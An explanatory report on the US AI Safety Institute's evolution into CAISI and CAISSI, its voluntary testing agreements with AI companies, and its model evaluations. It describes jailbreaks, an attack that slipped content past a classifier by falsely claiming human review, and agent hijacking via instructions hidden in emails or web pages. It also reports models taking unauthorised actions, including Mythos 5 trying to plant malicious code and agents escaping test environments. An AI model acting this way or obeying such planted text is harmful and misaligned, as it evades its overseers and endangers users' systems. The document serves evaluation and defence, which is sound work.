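In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Raimondo announced plans for a network of government institutes at the same time. The Commerce and State Departments hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November, and the United States chaired it. The initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

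The network's practical purpose was to help its members agree on how to test models. Two institutes can get different results from the same model if they phrase questions differently, give the model different tools or score its answers differently. Before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a joint test on one of Meta's Llama models to find such differences. If the members could agree on methods, a developer might not have to repeat similar tests for each government. The network could not bind its members or any company.

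The United States soon became less interested in leading this work. The Trump administration left the institute out of its delegation to the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its title and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the British institute as its coordinator. The network has continued to publish advice on evaluating models. The American and British institutes also kept working together, and NIST's list of the American institute's news includes a joint exercise from summer 2026.

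### What changed in June 2025

On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Five days earlier, Axios had reported that the administration planned to call the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership and that, according to a draft press release, it would keep largely the same responsibilities.

The table compares the institute's tasks under Biden, which come from several documents of 2023 and 2024, with the six tasks in Lutnick's statement.

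| Task | Before June 2025 | From June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing American models | Voluntary tests for safety, security and trustworthiness | Voluntary, unclassified tests for national security risks | Kept, but narrower |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Named in the October 2024 memorandum | Named as examples of "demonstrable risks" | Kept |
| Autonomous malicious behaviour; automated AI development | Named in the October 2024 memorandum | Not named | Dropped from the list |
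| AI-generated content | Standards for showing where content came from | Not named | Dropped from the list |
| Guidelines | Safety, security and testing | Security, plus help for industry with voluntary standards | Kept, with more emphasis on standards |
| Point of contact for developers | For testing models | For testing and joint research | Kept and widened |
| Work with other agencies | Through the TRAINS Taskforce | With the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Kept |
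| Foreign models | No separate task | Assess their capabilities, adoption, security flaws and hidden behaviour | Added |
| International work | Build a network of institutes and shared testing methods | Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation; seek US dominance of standards | New purpose |

The institute may still work on subjects missing from the new list. Lutnick introduced the three named risks with "such as", so his statement does not exclude tests for autonomous behaviour. The condition that risks be "demonstrable" could limit the institute's work more than the list does. Evaluators can show that a model finds software flaws, but it is harder to show that a future model would resist human control.

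NIST has kept some of its work on AI-generated content. Its Information Technology Laboratory, a separate part of the agency, still evaluates tools that detect deepfakes.

The work on foreign models was the largest addition. It includes looking for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently when given a particular input. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 expanded this work by calling for evaluations of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. According to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, the plan gives the institute seventeen tasks, including security research, national security evaluations and analysis of international competition.

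### A retreat from safety, or the same work?

Lutnick's statement supports both readings. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators, but then said the institute would make sure that AI systems met national security standards. Carvao (2025), writing the next day, found the language somewhat contradictory but saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. The complaint about regulation is also an odd reason to reform the institute, which had never had the power to regulate.

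A week before the announcement, Lutnick described the institute as a place where people could find out whether someone had checked a model and whether it was safe. "And we're not going to regulate it," he added, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The institute had played much the same role under Raimondo, checking models but not regulating them.

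Those who see a retreat can point to more than the new name. The Biden administration wanted the institute to address a wide range of harms, while Lutnick's list is almost entirely about national security and competition with other countries. In March 2025, *Wired* reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it sought in consortium members. A year later, NIST gave the institute five focus areas: AI adoption in the US economy, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. Those five areas do not make clear that the institute tests American models for dangerous capabilities.

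Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, took the opposite view. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the group as welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The group had reason to be polite because it wanted the new administration to keep the institute, but later events mostly support its view. The institute still tests models before release, has signed agreements with more developers and still leads the TRAINS Taskforce.

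For frontier models, I would give more weight to the institute's testing than to its name or list of focus areas. The institute did retreat, mainly on harms such as discrimination and misinformation, but it had done little work on those before 2025.

### From CAISI to CAISSI

The second name change followed Trump's order of 29 September 2026 on the term "super intelligence". NIST was using the new name by the next day, when it updated its careers page.

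The institute's formal tasks stayed the same. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* includes a copy of the institute's web page from March 2026, which lists six tasks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six, with "SI" in place of "AI". NIST also told job applicants that the seventeen tasks from the Action Plan "remain relevant".

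The new name may still mislead people, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human abilities, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* pointed out.

The subjects of the institute's work had begun to change anyway. On 16 October 2026 it published voluntary advice with the NSA and CISA on what developers should do when AI agents act outside their instructions during training or testing. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. An example would be an agent that breaks out of its test environment to reach another company's computers.

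The consortium contributed to this work through a task group on agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. That group was not among the six that NIST had announced in May. Keeping AI systems under human control was a main concern of AI safety researchers when Raimondo hired Christiano in 2024. Lutnick's 2025 list did not mention it. By late 2026, however, agents had escaped their limits in several real incidents, so the risk was "demonstrable" by his standard.

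## The testing agreements between the institute and AI companies

NIST cannot require companies to share unreleased models, so the institute's access depends on its agreements with five companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026.

### The memoranda of August 2024

OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute, a document that sets out how organisations intend to work together. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, and would study with the companies how to evaluate the models and reduce their risks. The institute also planned to work closely with UK AISI, its British counterpart, to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

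The agreements went further than the White House commitments of 2023, in which companies promised external testing without agreeing on who would do it. But as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, the memoranda are not legally binding. If OpenAI had released a model without showing it to the institute first, the institute could have complained but would probably have had nothing to enforce.

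California's legislature took a very different approach that same week when it passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state's attorney general seek penalties from those that didn't. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

### The renegotiation and the agreements of May 2026

The older agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, are still memoranda of understanding (MOUs). A Commerce Department spokesperson said that these partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST calls the three new documents "agreements".

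NIST has not said which terms it renegotiated. In 2024 it promised research across "a range of risk areas", while in 2026 it wrote almost entirely about national security and international competition, so the companies may have agreed to a narrower set of tests. They may also have agreed to deeper ones, since NIST said in 2026 that the agreements support testing in classified environments, which it had not mentioned in 2024.

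The new agreements cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research. Microsoft has published the fullest account of the research. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes plans to develop shared datasets and workflows with NIST for adversarial testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse a model. The aim is to make these tests more systematic, so that another team can repeat them and get the same result. Microsoft's separate agreement with UK AISI also covers how chatbots affect users in sensitive situations, a subject that does not appear in its description of the American work.

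The announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering mandatory review of models before release. Companies that already cooperated voluntarily would have had a better argument against such a rule. But the negotiations must have started before those reports, so the threat of regulation can't fully explain the agreements.

Anthropic renewed its agreement during a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026 after it refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that the company was still in court over the dispute when NIST announced the renegotiated agreements. Losing the government's business evidently doesn't prevent a developer from having its models tested by the institute.

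#### Meta

Tom's Hardware also wrote that every major American frontier lab now took part, but it overlooked Meta. Seven weeks later, *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) described Meta as the only major US developer without an agreement and reported tense negotiations with the Commerce Department. The administration was pressing the company to submit its latest models. Meta told Reuters that it would sign soon, according to *ABD’den Meta’ya denetim baskısı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sabah.

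Neither Meta nor NIST seems to have announced signing a testing agreement by early December 2026. Meta was invited to the White House's talks on cyber testing in August, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists it among the signers of the White House accord. The accord does not give the institute access to Meta's models. No sixth testing agreement with another developer appears to have been announced either.

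#### Unpublished texts

The institute and the companies do not appear to have published the text of any of the five agreements. Outsiders know them through press releases and company blog posts, which describe what the parties hope to do and leave out most of the conditions.

Britain has been a little more open. The UK government has published the full text of its *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, which is voluntary, not legally binding and has no effect on future procurement decisions. The memorandum covers much more than testing. It only mentions possible extensions of OpenAI's existing partnership with UK AISI, and it does not include the detailed terms on which British evaluators receive a model. Still, its publication suggests that a government can disclose the basic legal terms of such a partnership without revealing a company's secrets.

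### How an evaluation works

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is one of the more detailed public accounts of testing under these agreements. It covers work on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in 2025. The evaluators mainly tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters designed to detect jailbreaks, or inputs that get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic chose what to include in the account. The account usually describes the two institutes' work together, so it is hard to tell which of them found what.

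Anthropic gave the institutes several early versions of its classifiers before it released the models, which let evaluators look for weaknesses while engineers could still change the design. The company says its work with the institutes began as consultations and grew into ongoing access at various stages of development.

Anthropic shared the architecture of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities and detailed rules on which requests the classifiers should block, all of which would be useful to an attacker. The two sides agree on confidentiality terms, but these are not public. General law also provides some protection. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authorisation commits a crime, and agencies can withhold confidential business information from people who request government records. The institute has also looked for technical solutions. *CAISI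 Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) mentions the institute's work with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, on evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential.

**Evaluators receive several versions of the model.** Anthropic supplied versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected. Some were "helpful-only" models, trained to answer requests that the public version would refuse. When a model refuses to discuss a dangerous pathogen, evaluators cannot tell whether it has the knowledge, and a helpful-only version lets them find out. Evaluators can also develop an attack on an unprotected version and then refine it against versions with stronger defences.

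Anthropic also let the evaluators see the classifiers' scores. Unlike a normal attacker, who learns only whether an attempt failed, they could see how close it came to succeeding and adjust the next one.

Evaluators from across the government may take part if the subject requires it, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. If the test questions are secret, as they might be for nuclear weapons, the evaluators need a classified setting. Anthropic does not mention the taskforce or classified testing in its account, so the work on the classifiers may not have involved either.

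The evaluators report their findings to the company. At critical times, they and Anthropic were in contact every day. The evaluators found, for example, that they could get harmful material past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed it. Anthropic fixed that weakness directly. In another case, it restructured its safeguards because fixing only the one attack would have left similar attacks possible.

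**The company decides what to change and when to release the model.** Anthropic did not need either institute's approval to release Claude Opus 4 or 4.1. Anthropic says that the government teams found vulnerabilities before and after deployment, but does not say whether any finding delayed a release. Its account supports the claim that testing improved the safeguards, but does not show whether testing would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model on schedule.

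### What each side gains

The company gets help from skilled attackers. Private firms can hire good security researchers, but they can't easily hire people who know how foreign intelligence services operate or what makes a weapon design work. Microsoft says that testing for national security risks depends on expertise "uniquely held" by the two institutes and the agencies they work with. This is fairly plausible because some of the relevant knowledge is classified, although a company has reason to praise its partners when it signs an agreement.

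A government test may also help a company's reputation. In *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government*, Schwartz expected that an agency's "stamp of approval" would help OpenAI win public trust and that the company would not want competitors to get one first. However, the institute does not certify models as safe, so a company that presents a test as a stamp of approval overstates what the institute has given it.

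OpenAI also had a political motive for signing in 2024, when it was opposing California's bill. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we think it's important that this happens at the national level", according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI's later *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger institute, as part of a single national regime. In August 2026, OpenAI also asked the administration to put the Commerce Department's specialists at the centre of cyber testing, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026).

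OpenAI might support the institute because the institute's evaluators are competent or because the institute has no power to punish anyone, and the company's statements fit both explanations. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, which makes the second explanation somewhat less convincing, though a company can favour mandatory rules and still want to shape them.

The government mainly gains time and knowledge from the agreements. If officials learn in advance that a new model is much better at finding software flaws, they can warn agencies and the operators of critical systems before anyone uses it against them. NIST also wants to understand how American models compare with foreign ones. The institute's staff learn how safeguards fail in practice, which should improve the guidelines they publish for developers.

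### Which terms decide whether a test means anything

#### Time

A short test can show that a model is dangerous, but finding no danger is only weak evidence that the model is safe, because the evaluators may have run out of time. In late 2024, the institute and UK AISI published joint reports on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. The two institutes called their findings preliminary, partly because their time and resources were limited.

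OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the institute's testing of ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user. The institute received early access and used it to learn how the system was built. This helped it find two serious security flaws, but it attacked the product only after the release in July 2025. The evaluators at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, and found a way to do so only after further analysis. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

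UK AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 through the release of GPT-5 in August, and met OpenAI's staff about once a week. OpenAI concluded that ongoing work of this kind can be more valuable than a single test before each release. The classified cyber test under Executive Order 14409 has a 30-day access period, but NIST has not published a minimum access period for its own agreements.

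#### Depth of access

NIST says that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they sometimes don't. If evaluators get only the public version, they may underestimate what the model can do once someone has broken or removed its protections. Someone who stole the weights could easily copy them and would not need to keep the safeguards.

Deep access can also make a safeguard look weaker than it is. OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning of its monitoring models and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI notes that a real attacker would have neither advantage. A safeguard that fails under these conditions may still stop most criminals, but surviving them is much stronger evidence that it works. Test results are therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluators explain what access they had.

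Evaluators also need to know whether they tested the model that people will use. Developers often keep training and adjusting a model until shortly before release, so a favourable result on an early version may not apply to the final one.

#### The right to publish

The public does not know whether the institute can publish a result that a company wants to keep private. The institute has published joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but both appeared after the models had been released, and neither led to a public dispute.

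By September 2025, the institute was leaving more of the reporting to the companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) only briefly summarizes the work on Claude and ChatGPT Agent and refers readers to the companies' blog posts for the improvements. This is an odd arrangement for an independent evaluator. Both posts are informative, and OpenAI's is quite frank about its product's weaknesses, but a company is likely to prefer writing about flaws it has already fixed.

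#### What happens if a company declines

As far as outsiders can tell, a company that refuses to submit a model faces no penalty under the agreements. The clearest recent refusal involved the British institute, UK AISI. Citing the *Financial Times*, Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that in September 2026 Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Only selected American organisations can use Mythos 5.1, a version of Anthropic's most capable model, because it can do sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology.

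The decision worried British officials, but the government's public response was mild. The Cabinet Office said that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Officials had little reason to say anything harsher if they hoped to test the next model.

American officials have pressured Meta more openly, and the company then said it would sign a testing agreement. But neither side has announced one after several months of pressure, even though Meta had much to gain from good relations with the White House.

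### Can a body that depends on goodwill report bad news?

The main objection to voluntary testing is that companies can stop cooperating with an evaluator that embarrasses them. On this view, the institute may soften its conclusions or keep quiet to protect its access, even if no one asks it to.

Defenders of the system can reply that access has been real and extensive. By 5 May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. If the companies had wanted only the appearance of oversight, they could have offered a few finished products with all the safeguards in place instead of handing over unprotected models and internal documents.

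The figure of 40 is the institute's own count, and NIST has not published a list of the models, the dates or the access that evaluators had. NIST gave the number just after describing tests before release, assessments after release and other research, so it may include more than pre-deployment evaluations. If all the work took place after the first memoranda, the institute averaged about two evaluations a month. That is a respectable rate for a small organisation, but it measures only activity, since an evaluator that deferred to the companies could have completed as many.

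Whether the objection holds depends on who is supposed to hear the bad news. The institute seems able to tell a company that its safeguards are broken. Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted to know, because they would rather hear about a flaw from a friendly evaluator than from an attacker. The institute can probably tell the rest of the government too, because specialists from other agencies may take part in the tests, and neither the company nor the institute's management could easily hide an alarming result from them.

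The objection is strongest when it comes to informing the public. The institute has published critical evaluations of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, but anyone can download those models, so the institute does not need the developers' goodwill to test them. There is no well-known case in which it published a damaging result about an American model against the developer's wishes and still received the next model as usual. Such a case would be much better evidence against the objection than another 40 evaluations.

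The closest test of the objection, from Britain, is ambiguous. A few weeks before the release of Mythos 5.1, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during cyber tests, including an attempt to plant malicious code in a real software project. UK AISI therefore reported bad news about a leading company despite having no compulsory powers, but it then lost early access to that company's next model.

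This looks like retaliation, but two other decisions by Anthropic may also explain it. The company had paused some external cyber evaluations after several of its models broke into real systems, and it restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. The restriction is a weaker explanation than it sounds, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way and still let UK AISI test it. Unless the company explains itself publicly, other evaluators may reasonably conclude that they could lose access for being candid, even if that wasn't Anthropic's reason.

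A law requiring access would prevent outright refusals, but it might also make the testing worse in some ways. A company compelled to take part could submit only what the statute listed and have its lawyers review every answer. Anthropic's engineers, by contrast, spoke with evaluators daily and built special versions of their systems for them, and that kind of help is difficult to compel. Still, a legal minimum doesn't have to replace voluntary cooperation, and it would matter most for a company that doesn't want to cooperate.

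Publishing more about the existing tests would be an easier improvement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to rely on trust in institutions to accept AI's high-stakes outputs when they could have verifiable evidence. The institute could apply this principle to itself by releasing the agreements with commercial secrets removed, along with a list of completed evaluations and the access each involved. This would not require new powers from Congress, although the institute would presumably want the companies' consent.

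## What the institute's evaluations measured and found

Since 2025 the institute has published at least five evaluations of Chinese models, but apparently no full report on an American one. In its 2026 reports, the institute estimated that the best Chinese models were roughly six to eight months behind the best American ones in overall ability. The Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights and run the models on their own computers. Most of the figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that evaluators give to several models to compare their scores.

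### The joint tests of 2024 and the early work on hijacking

The institute's two reports on American models date from November and December 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. In US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the American team gave the model 40 public cybersecurity challenges. It solved 13, one fewer than the best comparison model. The institutes' *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 18, four more than the best comparison model. With only 40 challenges, one lucky solution moves the score by 2.5 percentage points, so the Claude result is effectively a tie.

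For the Claude report, the American team also tested publicly available jailbreaks, which got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. The two institutes added that other AI systems had the same weakness and that developers have further ways to prevent misuse.

The institute next looked at the hijacking of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. An attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and the agent follows them when it reads the text. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, describes tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simulated workplace. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. The institute and UK AISI then designed attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81 percent of the time on tasks they had set aside for testing. Repeated attempts also raised the average success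 rate across five malicious tasks, from 57 percent with one attempt to 80 percent with 25.

A model that resists last year's attacks may therefore still be easy to hijack. About a year later, the institute helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The models differed a lot in how often attacks on them succeeded, and the more capable ones weren't always more secure. Attacks that worked on a robust model often worked on less robust ones, but the reverse was much less common.

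### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

The first large evaluation of Chinese models appeared on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1). CAISI used 19 benchmarks to compare them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Opus 4.

The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks, despite DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the cheaper model as GPT-5 mini.

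The security results were worse for DeepSeek. Agents running on R1-0528, its most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow a hijacker's instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The jailbreak comparison is more useful than the hijacking one because it gives the actual rates, whereas "12 times more likely" could mean 12 percent against 1 percent or 96 percent against 8.

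CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

That December, CAISI published a shorter evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber tasks and mathematics. The scores only partly support this judgement. The two models tied at 40 percent on Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, but on CVE-Bench, which requires models to exploit known software vulnerabilities, Kimi scored 50.5 percent and V3.1 scored 36.7. GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent on Cybench and 65.6 on CVE-Bench, although Kimi narrowly beat it on one set of mathematics problems.

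To assess political content, CAISI now measured the share of Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agreed with. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 percent of them in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Testing only in English would have missed most of this agreement. CAISI had expanded its question set since September, so these figures cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones for DeepSeek.

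### The evaluations of 2026

#### DeepSeek V4 Pro

On 1 May 2026 CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, based on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's own tests suggested that V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) instead found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

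CAISI's estimate deserves more trust than DeepSeek's, mainly because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. A developer can run many tests and report the ones on which its model does well. CAISI also used two non-public sets of tasks, and V4 did relatively badly on both.

In a reversal of the 2025 finding on cost, V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text, but one model may need far more tokens than another for the same task, so CAISI compared the full cost of the tasks that both models solved. This method is sensible, though it leaves out money spent on failed attempts. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model that neither performed much worse than V4 nor cost much more per token.

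#### GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released three weeks earlier. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It estimated that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months before GLM-5.2, and that its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months before.

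The table gives some of CAISI's scores, in percent. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are Anthropic models, and GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's.

| Benchmark and task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attack flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome | 21.4 | No score | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
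| PortBench: rewrite a program in another programming language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fix real software bugs | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond: answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025: solve school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The science and mathematics questions in the last two rows have become too easy to show differences between these models. The cyber and software benchmarks still do, but they don't all rank the models in the same order. Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 at developing exploits (working attacks on software flaws), while GPT-5.5 did better on the hacking puzzles.

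GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks that CAISI sent it, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop exploits step by step in ten ExploitBench tasks. Its safeguards seem to react more to malicious wording than to dangerous tasks, and a competent attacker can leave out that wording. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

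GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, and none of 31 public attacks worked on it. CAISI then used an automated system that kept searching for new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as well as the American models.

These comparisons partly reflect how each company distributes its models. CAISI tested the American models' security and safeguards with the developers' filters switched on, as the public gets them. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without additional filters, as someone who downloads them would. This is a reasonable way to compare what an attacker can get, but makes it hard to tell whether a weakness comes from a Chinese developer's choices or from open release. Testing an American open-weight model would have helped separate the two. CAISI included one, gpt-oss, in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, but left American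 open-weight models out of the safeguard tests for GLM-5.2.

#### Kimi K3

The institute evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly with Britain and tested only its cyber abilities. The results came out on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, so defenders had a little warning. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports ExploitBench scores of 32 percent for Kimi K3 and 24 percent for GLM-5.2. CAISI had reported 21.4 percent for GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier, so small differences between reports probably shouldn't be given much weight.

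Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it in 20 of 41 tasks on average.

The evaluators also asked Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

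One success in ten attempts is enough for an attacker who can try ten times, but the simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

### How CAISI calculated the eight-month gap

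CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to combine DeepSeek V4's scores into a single measure. The method estimates how difficult each question is, so examiners can compare students who sat different exams. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions.

Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The method assumes that the probability of the model solving the task is

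p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its probability of solving the task is one half. CAISI estimated the abilities (θ) and difficulties (δ) that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving each of the five subject areas equal weight. It then put the abilities on a scale like chess Elo ratings, on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

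DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on this scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 means that its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 about 76 percent.

CAISI estimated V4's lag in months by comparing its score with those of earlier American models. V4 performed similarly to GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

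CAISI gives a margin of error of 28 points for V4's score, but the choice of benchmarks may matter more. V4 slightly outscored Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and one of the two science benchmarks. It trailed by 14 points on hacking puzzles, 16 on PortBench and 17 on abstract reasoning. Weighting the subjects differently would have changed the gap, and for some purposes a single average is of little use. An official worried about cyberattacks, for example, needs the cyber gap, which CAISI calculated separately for GLM-5.2.

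### Flaws in American products

The best-documented flaws that the institute found in an American product are two in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. According to OpenAI, they could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using in a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

The flaws were ordinary software vulnerabilities, which CAISI exploited by combining them with an attack that hijacked the AI agent. The full attack worked about half the time. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's engineers initially thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, while OpenAI says CAISI was the one that thought this. A conventional security test or a test of the model alone would probably have missed the danger.

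OpenAI quickly fixed both flaws, and Anthropic strengthened its jailbreak filters. NIST's statement about this work contains no test scores, so the only figure for how well the ChatGPT attack worked comes from OpenAI itself.

### Withheld test data and NIST's evaluation platform

Public benchmarks become less reliable with age. Once the questions and answers are online, they can end up in new models' training data, and a model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Developers can also deliberately train on similar tasks. The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret.

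CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private for this reason. DeepSeek V4 scored 74 percent on the public SWE-Bench Verified but 44 percent on PortBench, while GPT-5.5 scored 81 and 78 percent. DeepSeek may have trained on the public test, but the scores can't prove it, because the two benchmarks involve different work and Opus 4.8 also dropped sharply, from 87 percent to 61.

In July 2026 NIST announced a wider programme of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that it would provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs the programme separately from the institute, and NIST describes it as a "sequestered testbed environment" for researchers. Sequestered data stay under the evaluator's control, so a developer learns its model's score without getting the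 questions to train on. NIST's face recognition tests also use photographs that developers have not seen.

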